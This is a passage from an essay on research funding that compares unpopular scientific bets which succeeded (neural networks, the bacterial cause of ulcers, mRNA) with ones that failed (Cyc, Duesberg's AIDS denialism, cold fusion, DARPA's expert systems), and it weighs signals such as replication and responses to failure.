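Marvin Denicoff, who helped to fund AI at the ONR, recalled in an interview with Olazaran that in the 1960s the office had about $40,000 or $50,000, whereas ARPA could provide hundreds of thousands or even millions. He said Rosenblatt never attracted ARPA's kind of money because he wasn't offering a large practical benefit, and that the National Science Foundation didn't supply it either. Rosenblatt had also been involved in the peace movement during the Korean War and never received a security clearance, but the ONR still worked with him.

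Richard O'Brien, who headed biological sciences at Cornell, remembered it differently. In a tribute after Rosenblatt's death, he said that only a few years earlier Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants, which then disappeared because of the Mansfield amendment, a rule in the Pentagon's 1970 budget that limited it to research with direct military relevance. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. O'Brien may have been counting money for Rosenblatt's other work, which included experiments on transferring memories between rats, and figures in a tribute may be imprecise. Denicoff was speaking some twenty years after the events, but he was firm that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before 1969. The size of Rosenblatt's budget remains uncertain, but either way ARPA, which had by far the most to spend, had chosen the other side.

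The two officials who had dealt with Rosenblatt's funding doubted that ARPA's money would have made the difference. Marshall Yovits, who had approved the early grants, thought a large machine would have been "pointless" before engineers could put very large numbers of components on one chip. Denicoff thought that, in general, a funding programme makes 80% or 90% of its progress within a few years, after which progress is slow and difficult. This is the saturation curve from Kitcher's model. He added that he had lost count of the researchers who told him that one more year and another million dollars would have been enough.

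Both men had some reason to want to believe they hadn't underfunded a great idea. Still, Yovits's point about machines is convincing, and Rosenblatt's own list of problems supports it. In 1962 the perceptron mainly lacked a way to train several layers, and paying a few mathematicians to work on that would have cost much less than a roomful of hardware.

### How neural networks survived

Neural network research continued during the 1970s, mostly under other names and outside the United States. Olazaran lists researchers in Britain, Germany, Finland and Japan, and a few in the United States, who used networks to model memory, vision or brain development. A British government review of AI in 1973 gave research on the nervous system as much attention as symbolic AI. A funder looking only at American AI departments would have thought neural network research had nearly stopped.

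Defenders of neural networks had one argument that the theorems about single-layer machines didn't affect. In 1982 Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that a neuron takes a few thousandths of a second to respond, while a person recognises a face in a few tenths of a second. The brain must therefore do it in fewer than about a hundred sequential steps, although the AI programs of the time needed millions. So the brain must do many things at once, as a neural network does. This was good evidence that large parallel networks could be intelligent, because the brain is one, but it didn't show how to train them.

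Neural networks revived in the mid-1980s, when several researchers who called their approach parallel distributed processing popularised back-propagation, a method for training multilayer networks. It works backwards from the error at the output, layer by layer, and calculates how a small change in each connection would affect that error. It then adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error and repeats with the next example. Rosenblatt's work had lacked this sort of procedure. Computers were also much faster by then, and symbolic AI was struggling with speech, images and common sense.

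Enthusiasm faded again in the following years. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the leaders of the revival, was by then used to discouragement. When he was a student, his adviser told him every week that he was wasting his time, according to Toronto Life. He later left the United States, partly because he disliked relying on a field funded by the Defense Department, and accepted an offer from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which draws on public and private money. Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, dates his CIFAR fellowship to 1987 and says Canada's natural sciences council also supported him.

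In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to start the Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception programme. Hinton led it for ten years, and Yann LeCun was an early member. Sandusky's history gives no budget. Some accounts give a figure of about $10 million over ten years, but it is unconfirmed and not a sound basis for estimating value for money.

The effect of the money is clearer than the amount. In U of T News' *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of Computing', given to Hinton*, Hinton says it allowed the three of them to work together again. They met regularly and held small unofficial meetings before an annual conference in Vancouver, where they could discuss unpublished ideas without explaining the basics. He particularly credits Chaviva Hosek, then head of CIFAR, who understood the point quickly, and a senior colleague of hers who helped draft the proposal. The programme's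 first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants. CIFAR has also been patient. Its page for the programme, now called *Learning in Machines & Brains*, lists renewals in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun tend to cite CIFAR when asked what kept neural network research going, according to a Toronto Star article quoted in ArnoldIT's *Neural Networks Finally Have Their Day* (2015). They benefited from CIFAR and are grateful to it, so this is weak evidence about what would have happened without its support. All three already had jobs at universities or companies, and Hinton had been working on neural networks for decades. CIFAR probably mattered most in recruiting students and bringing together scattered researchers who believed in the approach.

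Opinion changed in 2012, when Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered ImageNet, a public competition in recognising objects in photographs, and almost halved the next-best error rate. Their system was a version of a network design that LeCun had used years earlier to read handwriting, with what Hinton called "a few extra tricks". Such competitions suit unpopular ideas because entrants only have to score well, not persuade a sceptical reviewer first. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that the field's reliance on such benchmarks set the stage for deep learning. The outsiders of 2004 have since become the majority, and Koch and Peterson think the same reliance helped to concentrate the field on ever larger networks, which has held back work on problems such as explaining what AI systems do.

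Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for their work on neural networks.

### Whether earlier money would have helped

An *enabling technology* is something outside an idea, such as faster hardware, that is needed to show the idea works. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that neural networks could not be shown to work until one arrived. She calls it a "hardware lottery" when an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

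Training a neural network is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor handles instructions one after another and fetches data from memory through a single narrow channel, so it could not keep up with networks that had many layers. Graphics processors, which engineers had developed for video games and animation, do huge numbers of simple operations at the same time, and in the 2000s researchers found that they could train networks on them. Hooker notes that in 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and that a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

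Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to master LISP or Prolog, languages that suited logical rules but were awkward for neural networks. Good tools for neural networks appeared only in the 2000s.

A funder would have struggled to buy the right hardware sooner, though several people tried to build it. The Connection Machine of 1985 ran many operations in parallel, but its designers had built it mainly for the symbolic programs of the day, and the company behind it went bankrupt after losing its DARPA funding. Special chips for neural networks appeared in the 1990s but soon disappeared for lack of a consumer market. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip today takes two or three years and costs $30 million to $80 million. People buying video games unknowingly paid for repeated rounds of chip development, which a research charity could hardly have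 afforded.

The answer therefore depends on the decade and on what the money was for. In the 1960s, money for a larger perceptron would have been wasted, but money for a little more theory might have helped a great deal. Hooker dates the first version of back-propagation to 1963, a year after Rosenblatt published his list of problems, but neural network researchers took more than twenty years to make it their standard tool. If someone had applied it to neural networks in 1965, small multilayer networks might have become useful a decade or more earlier than they did, since LeCun's handwriting reader didn't need graphics processors. By the 1990s the training method was available, and large grants would mostly have bought slow experiments on unsuitable machines.

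Nobody can test these guesses, and Hooker admits that it is hard to say whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. But if an enabling technology is missing, the best use of a small grant may be to keep a few competent people working until it arrives, which is roughly what CIFAR did. This makes sense only if there is some reason to expect the technology. For neural networks there was, because computing had been getting steadily cheaper for decades. In 1987, Terrence Sejnowski estimated from that trend that the computing power of a brain would cost about $3 million by 2015, though he thought getting there would take new kinds of hardware.

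Hooker's argument also makes it harder to call neural networks "right". If they once looked hopeless because the hardware didn't suit them, they may now look better than their rivals because they have chips designed for them and the rivals never did. She gives the example of capsule networks, a design meant to fix weaknesses in standard image recognition, which runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips that are now standard.

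### Ulcers before and after Palmer

The standard story about ulcers also centers on one publication. In this account, some doctors in the early twentieth century thought stomach acid caused ulcers, while others blamed bacteria. Then in 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined stomach tissue from 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy, and found no bacteria. He had used a stain that doesn't show spiral bacteria well, but his authority settled the matter for thirty years, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, working in Perth, found the bacterium responsible, now called *Helicobacter pylori*.

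Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether there had been a bacterial school for Palmer to destroy. They searched the medical database PubMed for English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953 and found 162 relevant ones. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those did so only in a list or a passing remark. The string "acid" appeared in 145 papers. It occurred almost 15 times per paper on average, compared with less than 0.5 times for "bacter".

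A wider search gives a simple test of Palmer's influence. Of 2,579 PubMed records on peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953, ten also mentioned bacteria, compared with 13 of 3,251 from 1954 to 1964, or 0.4% in both periods. Most of the first ten had nothing to do with bacteria as a cause, so these numbers are mostly noise, but the search found little earlier research on bacterial causes that could have collapsed after 1954.

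Radomski and colleagues set out their study's limits. The study covers only papers in English, and software rather than people assigned the subject labels for 80 of the 186 search results, so it may have missed some bacterial papers. Citation records from the period are too patchy to show how many people relied on Palmer. The search begins in 1943, so it can't show when or how quickly interest disappeared. Even so, four papers in 162 is very few for one of two supposedly competing schools.

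It also removes Zollman's historical example, since hardly anyone was still testing the bacterial theory when Palmer's misleading result spread. Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find a replacement, because a famous wrong result usually starts a controversy and reaches more people who might spot the mistake. The mechanism in the model could still be real, but it has lost its best-known historical support.

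If Palmer didn't end interest in the bacterial theory, earlier failures probably did much to discredit it. Fenton Turck linked ulcers to *Bacillus coli* in the early twentieth century, but others couldn't reproduce his findings. Edward Rosenow then blamed streptococci, which he thought spread through the blood from infected teeth, tonsils and sinuses. He recommended that surgeons remove these sources. His work was well known, but later researchers using his technique couldn't replicate it, and removing every possible source of infection was dangerous and impossible. By 1940 his theory had been flatly rejected. Both men were right that a bacterium was involved but identified the wrong one, and Rosenow also looked in the wrong part of the body.

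Meanwhile, treatment based on the acid theory was helping patients. Lester Dragstedt showed that high acidity alone could produce ulcers, and in the 1940s he introduced an operation that cut the nerve controlling acid secretion. It remained the most effective and reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Many doctors also blamed stress, especially after ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War. Pathologists occasionally reported bacteria in the stomach, but they took them for contamination or a result of the ulcer. It was therefore reasonable in 1950 to think the bacterial theory unlikely.

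They were much weaker reasons not to test it. In 1940, a small, inconclusive study by Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron had found spiral bacteria in some ulcer patients. Freedberg and Barron had warned that the kind of stain Palmer later used was unsuitable, and Palmer cited them. Šešelja and Christian Straßer have argued that the theory was still worth pursuing in the 1950s, because researchers had the means to answer each of the main objections. Repeating the search with a silver stain would have needed no new technology and cost very little compared with decades of ulcer operations.

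Warren and Marshall more or less did this on their salaries. Warren, a pathologist at the Royal Perth Hospital, noticed curved bacteria in stomach samples in 1979, and Marshall, a trainee doctor there, joined him two years later. In their study of 100 patients, they found the bacteria in all thirteen who had duodenal ulcers. Sceptics could reply that many people carry the bacteria without getting an ulcer, and that ulcers might make the stomach easier to infect. In a famous 1984 experiment, Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach, but he was the only subject and he didn't get an ulcer.

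A trial that Marshall and colleagues published in 1988 was better evidence. Among patients whose bacteria persisted after treatment, 84% of healed ulcers came back within a year, compared with 21% among those whose bacteria had gone. Acid treatments had never produced such lasting cures. In 1994, ten years after the first full paper, a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection. That was a long wait for patients, but far short of a lifetime of neglect for the researchers. Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

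### Messenger RNA

Messenger RNA, or mRNA, carries instructions from a cell's DNA to the machinery that makes proteins. If doctors could deliver synthetic mRNA into cells, a patient's body could make its own medicine or vaccine. This idea had experimental support by 1990, when researchers at the University of Wisconsin injected mRNA into the muscles of mice and the muscles produced the protein it encoded.

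Most biologists still thought mRNA was a poor basis for a drug. Enzymes destroy it within minutes, it doesn't enter cells easily, and DNA seemed a more stable way to do much the same thing. Synthetic mRNA also turned out to provoke inflammation, which made the problem harder than they had thought.

Katalin Karikó, a Hungarian biochemist, worked on mRNA at the University of Pennsylvania from 1989. Reviewers repeatedly rejected her grant applications, and in 1995 the university demoted her. She could stay only because senior colleagues found room for her in their laboratories. At that point she could get cells to make proteins from mRNA, but she could not prevent the inflammation it caused. A reviewer in 1995 could reasonably doubt that her work would lead to a treatment, but demoting her was a harsh response to that doubt.

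In the late 1990s she began working with Drew Weissman, an immunologist who wanted to make an HIV vaccine. They found that immune cells reacted strongly to synthetic mRNA but hardly at all to some natural kinds of RNA, which contain many chemically modified building blocks, or nucleosides. Karikó and Weissman replaced one of the four standard nucleosides, uridine, with modified versions such as pseudouridine, and the immune cells largely stopped reacting. *Nature* rejected their paper on the finding, and *Immunity* published it in 2005. In 2008 they reported that mRNA with pseudouridine also produced much more protein than unmodified mRNA.

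Weissman's grants from the National Institutes of Health largely paid for this work. The agency had rejected Karikó's own applications, so it funded the discovery without ever deciding to back her. A funding system with many routes to a grant can support unpopular research by accident, if a researcher who has won funding brings in a colleague who has not.

Hardly anyone responded to the 2005 paper at first, but companies then took up the work faster than the story of neglect suggests. BioNTech and Moderna, which later made Covid-19 vaccines, started in 2008 and 2010. In 2013 the drug company AstraZeneca paid Moderna $240 million, and DARPA, the agency that had once passed over Rosenblatt, awarded it up to $25 million. BioNTech hired Karikó the same year. In late 2020 large trials found that both firms' vaccines prevented about 95% of symptomatic cases. Karikó and Weissman received the Nobel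 Prize in 2023.

Their modification was probably essential. A third company, CureVac, used unmodified mRNA in its first Covid-19 vaccine, which was only about 48% effective in 2021. But CureVac also used a smaller dose, and its vaccine faced newer variants of the virus, so the lack of modification may not explain the whole difference.

Messenger RNA vaccines also needed another technology, tiny droplets of fat that protect the mRNA and carry it into cells. Other scientists had spent years developing such droplets for different drugs, and in 2018 regulators first approved a medicine that used them to deliver RNA. If Karikó had received every grant she applied for in the 1990s, she might have discovered the value of modified nucleosides several years earlier, but she would still have had no good way to get the modified mRNA into cells.

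### What the three share

In all three cases the critics had sound objections to an early version of the idea, but a different version succeeded. Single-layer perceptrons can't tell whether exactly one input is on, Turck's and Rosenow's bacteria don't cause ulcers, and unmodified mRNA is inflammatory. The majority mistakenly treated the failure of one version as almost equally strong evidence against the others. A funder could have asked at the time whether an objection applied to the whole idea or only to the current version, and Minsky and Papert had practically answered that question for multilayer networks. But supporters of bad ideas also say that the next version will work, as Denicoff had heard many times.

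The minorities could also point to physical facts that the objections did not refute. Brains recognise faces, Freedberg and Barron had seen spiral bacteria in patients, and mouse muscle had made protein from injected mRNA. These facts did not show that the bets would succeed, but they gave supporters a better basis for their position than confidence.

Argument alone persuaded few people. The image competition, the ulcer trial and the vaccine trials produced results that outsiders could understand without first accepting the minority's theory. All three came late, though the neural network and mRNA results could hardly have come much earlier. The ulcer trial could have, since doctors had the stains, the microscopes and, from the 1940s, antibiotics, and its delay looks the least excusable of the three.

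The legends are wrong in different ways. The ulcer story is the least accurate, since Palmer's study seems to have changed very little. *Perceptrons* did some harm, mainly by discouraging newcomers, but the decline had begun years earlier. In both stories, a single influential publication gets the blame, so a funder who believed them might worry most about famous mistakes. The records suggest a less visible danger, in which an early version fails, people drift into work that is going better, and nobody comes back to check. Karikó was rejected and demoted, but her legend omits the federal grants that paid for the key experiments and the many other people working on mRNA and on ways to deliver it.

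## Minority bets that failed, and what set them apart

The researchers who championed neural networks, a bacterial cause for ulcers, and mRNA persisted for years while most of their colleagues thought they were wasting their time. A funder can learn from their habits only if people whose ideas failed behaved differently. Three well-known failures, all with able and stubborn defenders, allow a comparison: Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge; Peter Duesberg's denial that HIV causes AIDS; and cold fusion.

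### Cyc and the pump that never primed

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas. It makes a good comparison with neural networks, another proposed route to general intelligence, which were reviving at about the same time. Lenat thought computer programs broke down outside their specialities because they lacked facts too obvious for anyone to print, such as that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. He planned for his staff to type in these facts in a formal language until Cyc knew enough to learn the rest by reading.

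Lenat had a good argument for entering common-sense knowledge by hand. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) compares a sentence in which the police arrest demonstrators because "they" feared violence with one in which "they" advocated it. Readers need to know something about police and demonstrators to work out who "they" are. A program therefore needs common sense to read properly, but it has no easy way to acquire common sense without reading. Lenat proposed to give the program roughly a million handwritten facts to start with. Most of the field was then enthusiastic about machine learning and language understanding, which he regarded as attempts to avoid this work. He says he began "knowing we had little chance of success", because he saw no alternative.

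The original plan for CYC was more candid about failure than most grant proposals. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) proposed in *CYC* to encode 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, one of each kind, and then the other 30,000 or so. At a paragraph per person per day, this would take about 150 person-years over a decade. They listed eight goals and, for each, described what they would do if they missed it. If they were not close to encoding the 400 articles after a few years, they would rethink the entire project.

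They also proposed a good way to tell whether the knowledge already entered was making new articles easier to add. Each new article then required dozens of new common-sense entries, and they guessed that the number would fall to about 0.1 per article after a few thousand articles. A funder could have asked for that figure every year. But the team soon decided to encode what encyclopedias leave out, so articles stopped being a useful measure of progress. Three decades later, Davis (2016) was still asking in *Evaluating CYC* whether the 400 articles were part of the goal.

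The plan also included a way to explain away failure. Lenat and colleagues wrote that if connecting Cyc to other programs didn't improve those programs, Cyc might not be big enough yet.

Lenat's forecasts for Cyc kept changing. According to Dignity Memorial's obituary, *Douglas Lenat*, he told *Time* in 1986 that even approaching success would take 350 person-years, and the project eventually took more than 2,000. Another of his estimates from that year, at least 1,000 person-years and probably twice that, was much closer. In 1995, when Cyc should have been starting to read and learn, he had very high hopes for both in the next ten years. In 2001 he expected internet volunteers to help Cyc reach 100 million assertions by 2007. It had about 30 million when he died in 2023, and it still wasn't learning by itself.

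Lenat's own figures give a rough check on whether the system had begun to teach itself. By 1995, 100 person-years of work had produced about a million facts, or 10,000 per person-year. The obituary's totals, 25 million rules in 2,000 person-years, come to 12,500 per person-year, a quarter more after almost thirty years. Counting rules is a crude measure, and Lenat himself called the exact number a red herring, but a system that had begun to teach itself should have raised output by much more than that.

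Liu's *Cyc* puts the project's cost at $200 million and finds no evidence that the system ever had general intelligence. Davis, who is sympathetic to the project's goal, reports that AI researchers mostly regard Cyc as an elaborate failure and that very few outsiders have used it. He also points out that its customers kept paying for thirty years, so they must have been reasonably satisfied. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), published when Cyc went on wider sale, described how Cyc had spotted possible insider dealing by inferring that two people who once sat next to each other knew each other. Cyc became a modest business, far short of what Lenat had promised.

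Supporters of neural networks also said that their systems would work once they were big enough. One difference is that they could show partial results to people who didn't accept the theory, first in handwriting recognition and later in the ImageNet competition. Cyc didn't compete on public benchmarks, and Davis says anyone asked to name something interesting it had done would be largely at a loss.

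Neural networks eventually undermined Lenat's main argument as well. He had written that statistics could not settle who "they" referred to in the sentence about the police. Language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, now routinely resolve such pronouns without anybody typing in facts about demonstrators. Marcus reasonably argues in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that getting machines to reason about common sense was still the right problem to work on, but Lenat was wrong about which methods could solve it.

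### Duesberg and the cause of AIDS

Barry Marshall was a little-known junior doctor when he swallowed his bacteria in 1984, but Peter Duesberg was a distinguished virologist at Berkeley whom a California museum had named Scientist of the Year in 1971. In March 1987 Duesberg published a 22-page paper in *Cancer Research* that found no good evidence that HIV was necessary for AIDS, according to the journalist Deer's *Peter Duesberg*. He thought the virus was harmless. He blamed long-term recreational drug use and the antiretroviral drugs that doctors gave patients, according to Time's *Questioning the Origin of AIDS* (2012).

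Duesberg had a fair point at first. David Sanders, a virologist who had been a graduate student in his department, recalled that Duesberg was correct to say nobody fully understood how HIV caused disease (*Pioneered Work on AIDS, Shock His Peers*, an obituary reprinted by the blogger adamfoxie, 2026). But the same sort of complaint had also misled geologists about continental drift. Researchers can have strong evidence that one thing causes another long before they know how.

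Haemophiliacs provided a good test. Many had caught HIV from clotting factor made from donated blood, while others had used clotting factor and escaped infection. If Duesberg was right, the two groups should have died at similar rates. In 1991 he challenged researchers to produce evidence on the question, and in 1995 Sarah Darby and colleagues reported death rates for British patients with severe haemophilia. Those without HIV had continued to die at about 8 per 1,000 a year. Among those with HIV, the rate had risen to about 81 per 1,000 by the early 1990s.

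The second test was similar to the one that settled the ulcer dispute. In Marshall's trial, most ulcers did not return after the bacteria were removed. From 1996, doctors treated AIDS patients with combinations of drugs that suppress HIV, and deaths fell sharply. If Duesberg's theory were right, these drugs should have made patients worse, but he did not give it up.

Duesberg's dissent did the most damage once a government took it seriously. In 2000 he served on a panel advising South African president Thabo Mbeki, whose administration was slow to provide antiretroviral drugs. Deer cites estimates that denialism there led to 300,000 premature deaths and 35,000 preventable infections of infants. Duesberg was not solely responsible, since others had denied the accepted explanation of AIDS before him and Mbeki made his own decisions. After Duesberg died, the Gulf Today opinion column *Farewell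 to Duesberg, a godfather of scientific disinformation* (2026) argued that his influence continues through Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, who has endorsed the view that HIV is not the cause of AIDS.

Funding a test of Duesberg's idea in 1987 would have been defensible, and even useful, because it would have produced the haemophilia figures sooner. That would have been pursuing the idea, which Kitcher distinguishes from believing it. South Africa's government acted on a belief in the idea when it withheld treatment, even though the idea had already failed its tests.

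### Cold fusion, then and now

In March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium collected in a palladium electrode, and they measured more heat than they thought any chemical reaction could produce. People took the claim seriously because Fleischmann was a Fellow of the Royal Society.

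Physicists had a simple numerical objection. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, about half the time they produce a neutron and a helium nucleus, and otherwise a proton and a nucleus of tritium. The average energy released is about 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules. One watt of heat would therefore need

1 ÷ (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² fusions a second

and would release nearly a trillion neutrons every second. Anyone working next to the jar would have been in serious danger. Fleischmann and Pons were in good health, so either the heat didn't come from fusion or it came from some unknown kind that produced almost no neutrons.

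The experiment was also cheap to repeat, and laboratories around the world tried it within weeks. Most found nothing, and some that had announced positive results withdrew them. In November 1989, a panel reporting to the US Department of Energy found the evidence unpersuasive and advised against a special programme, though it was sympathetic to modest support for well-designed experiments. When the department commissioned another review in 2004, the 18 reviewers were about evenly split on whether the cells produced extra heat, but most were unconvinced that nuclear reactions were involved. The review's conclusions were much the same as those of 1989. Instruments had improved a good deal by then, but the evidence was not much clearer.

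Supporters of cold fusion often said that the failed replications had used the wrong palladium or hadn't got enough deuterium into it. That was possible, and the right response was to find a recipe that worked in a sceptic's laboratory, but they never found one.

In 2015, Google convened and funded a group from several institutions to re-examine cold fusion. The group reported in *Nature* in 2019 that it had found no evidence for cold fusion but had identified some questions worth pursuing, according to GPS Daily's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates*. One member, Curtis Berlinguette of the University of British Columbia, later built a bench-top particle accelerator that fires deuterium into palladium.

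Chen, Maiwald and colleagues (2025), in *Electrochemical loading enhances deuterium fusion rates in a metal target*, describe a machine in which a beam loads deuterium into one side of a metal target and causes some fusion there. An electrochemical cell loads more deuterium from the other side, which gives the beam more nuclei to hit and raises the fusion rate by 15%. The team detected neutrons, which are direct evidence of fusion, rather than relying on heat measurements. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) notes that the machine uses far more energy than it produces. Ball, in *Has the case for fusion gone cold*, is right that this doesn't vindicate Fleischmann and Pons, since the speed of the beam's particles already causes fusion in such a machine.

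In August 2026 Berkeley Lab (2026), one of the institutions behind the 2025 paper, advertised a related method that uses alpha particles from a radioactive source to trigger fusion inside metals loaded with deuterium. It is meant to be a compact source of radiation and heat that users can switch on and off. Google's money therefore helped produce some respectable physics on a neighbouring question. A funder might reasonably count that as a return on re-examining a discredited idea, but cold fusion itself is still a failure.

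### A popular bet that fell short

Funders who stick with the majority can also lose. In 1982 Japan's government began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that would reason by logic. American officials used the threat from this project to win money from Congress for DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion. One of the programme's main aims was to greatly improve expert systems, then the most fashionable part of AI. These programs apply hundreds or thousands of handwritten rules to a problem such as diagnosing an infection.

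Gwern's *ARPA and SCI* reviews Roland and Shiman's history of the programme. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA wanted 30,000 rules running at 12,000 a second. The hardware to do this arrived, but the software didn't. Large sets of rules produced too many combinations to search, and nobody found a practical way to write down everything an expert knows. After four years the responsible manager was ready to end the contracts with the two companies meant to supply a general-purpose expert system.

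One warning was available from the start. MYCIN, a well-known medical system, had taken 20 person-years to produce 475 rules. At that pace, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years. Faster computers would not have shortened this work, which was the slowest part of the job.

Some researchers were privately worried too. At a 1984 conference panel, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Drew McDermott described a "deep unease" among people who had been in the field for more than about four years, despite the commercial excitement. A funder who looked only at the market would have missed the experts' doubts.

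Strategic Computing did have successes. It supported work on parallel computers and a service that turned students' and researchers' chip designs into working chips for a few hundred dollars. Its self-driving vehicles were nearly useless, but they led to the vehicles in DARPA's later robot races. Roland and Shiman say that one of its planning programs, used to organise transport in the 1991 Gulf War, saved the Pentagon more than all of Strategic Computing had cost. Gwern is more critical of the Fifth Generation project, which most Western assessments describe as a failure or at least not very productive.

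Expert systems got their hardware and had little use for it, which is almost the reverse of Hooker's account of neural networks. A funder in 1983 could have asked both groups what they would do with a thousand times more computing power. The expert-system builders could have run the same rules faster, while the neural network researchers could have trained bigger networks on more examples. The question would have helped but not settled the matter, because nobody yet knew that bigger networks would be much better.

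### Comparing the signals

The table compares the six minority bets with the expert systems of Strategic Computing and gives the date of any signal that took time to appear.

| Signal | Neural networks | Ulcer bacteria | mRNA | Cyc | Duesberg | Cold fusion | Expert systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eminent backers | Few after 1971 | Few | Few | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ridicule or dismissal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little |
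| Long persistence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independent replication | Yes, on simple tasks | Failed before 1940, later succeeded | Yes, for making protein | Outsiders could hardly try | No | Mostly failed | Yes, on narrow tasks |
| Tested answer to the main objection | Mid-1980s | 1988 | 2005 | None | None | None | None |
| Results improved with resources | Obvious by 2012 | Not applicable | After 2005 | Size did, ability barely | Not applicable | No | Little |
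| Cheap decisive test | No | Yes, passed late | Yes, for inflammation | Partial, little used | Yes, failed | Yes, failed | No |
| Response to failure | New training method | Different bacterium | Modified molecule | Later deadline | Same claim | Blamed materials | Ended contracts |

All six minority bets involved both ridicule and persistence, so neither helps distinguish the bets that failed from those that proved right (the likelihood ratio here is about 1). Both may still affect who survives long enough to be noticed.

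Eminent backers are more common among the failures, probably because of selection bias. Duesberg's mistake is famous largely because he was already a famous scientist. An unknown virologist with the same theory would have been forgotten and left out of the table.

Replication is a better test. Attempts to replicate cold fusion ran into trouble within weeks, whereas two groups had got cells to make protein from synthetic mRNA by the mid-1990s. But replication can mislead in both directions. Nobody could reproduce Turck's or Rosenow's results, so a funder in 1940 would have judged the bacterial theory a failure. Expert systems had worked in several laboratories, but on much smaller problems than those DARPA had in mind, and success on a small problem is weak evidence that a method will work on a large one.

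All of the winning bets, and none of the losing ones, produced a tested answer to the main objection, but the answers came late. Someone looking for one in neural networks in 1975, ulcers in 1980 or mRNA in 1995 would have found nothing, just as with Cyc. Such an answer is a good reason to increase a grant quickly, as funders might have done after Karikó and Weissman's 2005 paper, but it couldn't have justified the early support that kept the work going.

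It was even harder to tell in advance whether results would improve with more resources. For neural networks, the evidence of this became overwhelming only around 2012, and by then the research hardly needed charitable funding.

A cheap, decisive test shows where funders can learn the most from a small grant, but not whether the idea is good, since good and bad ideas can both have one. Researchers ran such a test on cold fusion almost at once but took decades to run one on the ulcer theory, which was far more plausible.

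How people respond to failure looks like the most promising early signal. Karikó and Weissman altered the part of their molecule that was causing the trouble, whereas Duesberg changed nothing important. Cyc is harder to classify because Lenat's team made many changes. They adopted a more expressive logical language, dropped numerical estimates of certainty and sorted facts into separate contexts. A sympathetic observer in 1995 would have credited Cyc with a new design. The changes made facts easier to store and use, but they didn't show that a larger store of facts would begin to learn, which was the prediction that kept failing. A funder should therefore ask whether a change addresses the specific failure, and what result would show that it had worked.

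### Lakatos's test of progress

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a more general version of this test around 1970. He thought scientists work in research programmes, each with a hard core of ideas that its supporters refuse to give up and other assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. A programme is progressive if the adjustments predict new facts and some of the predictions come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures.

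This describes several of the cases well. By 2008 mRNA research was clearly progressive, because the modification that reduced the immune response also increased protein production. Cold fusion was degenerating by the early 1990s, and so was Duesberg's theory once the haemophilia figures were available. Cyc looked much the same by 2005, after two decades of missing its own forecasts.

Lakatos's criterion works badly when a funder of unpopular research most needs it. In 1975 neural networks had an unsolved training problem and few new successes. By 1950 two versions of the bacterial theory of ulcers had failed. In 1995 Karikó could not stop her mRNA from causing inflammation. A funder applying the criterion strictly would have judged the first two to be degenerating and found little progress in the third. Expert systems looked very progressive in 1983, with successes in chemistry, medicine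 and configuring computers. The same funder would have backed them and turned down all three ideas that later proved right.

Lakatos knew that a degenerating programme could recover, so he allowed scientists to stay with one as long as they were honest about its record. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard with no time limit doesn't rule anything out. Lakatos answered that journals could still reject these scientists' papers and research foundations could refuse to fund them.

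His advice to foundations seems too harsh for small grants, which may be enough to keep a stalled programme going until the method or machine it needs becomes available. His test is better suited to large grants. Before paying for any expansion after 1995, Cyc's funders could have required it to show a new ability that outsiders could check, such as learning correct facts from ordinary text without help.

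### How much seven cases can show

With only seven cases, a signal that has nothing to do with success could separate the three winners from the four losers by chance. If a coin toss decided whether each case showed the signal, the separation would be perfect, in one direction or the other, one time in 64. With eight such signals, the chance that at least one separates them perfectly is about 12%. Two rows of the table come close to a perfect separation, and one of them implies that eminent supporters are a bad sign.

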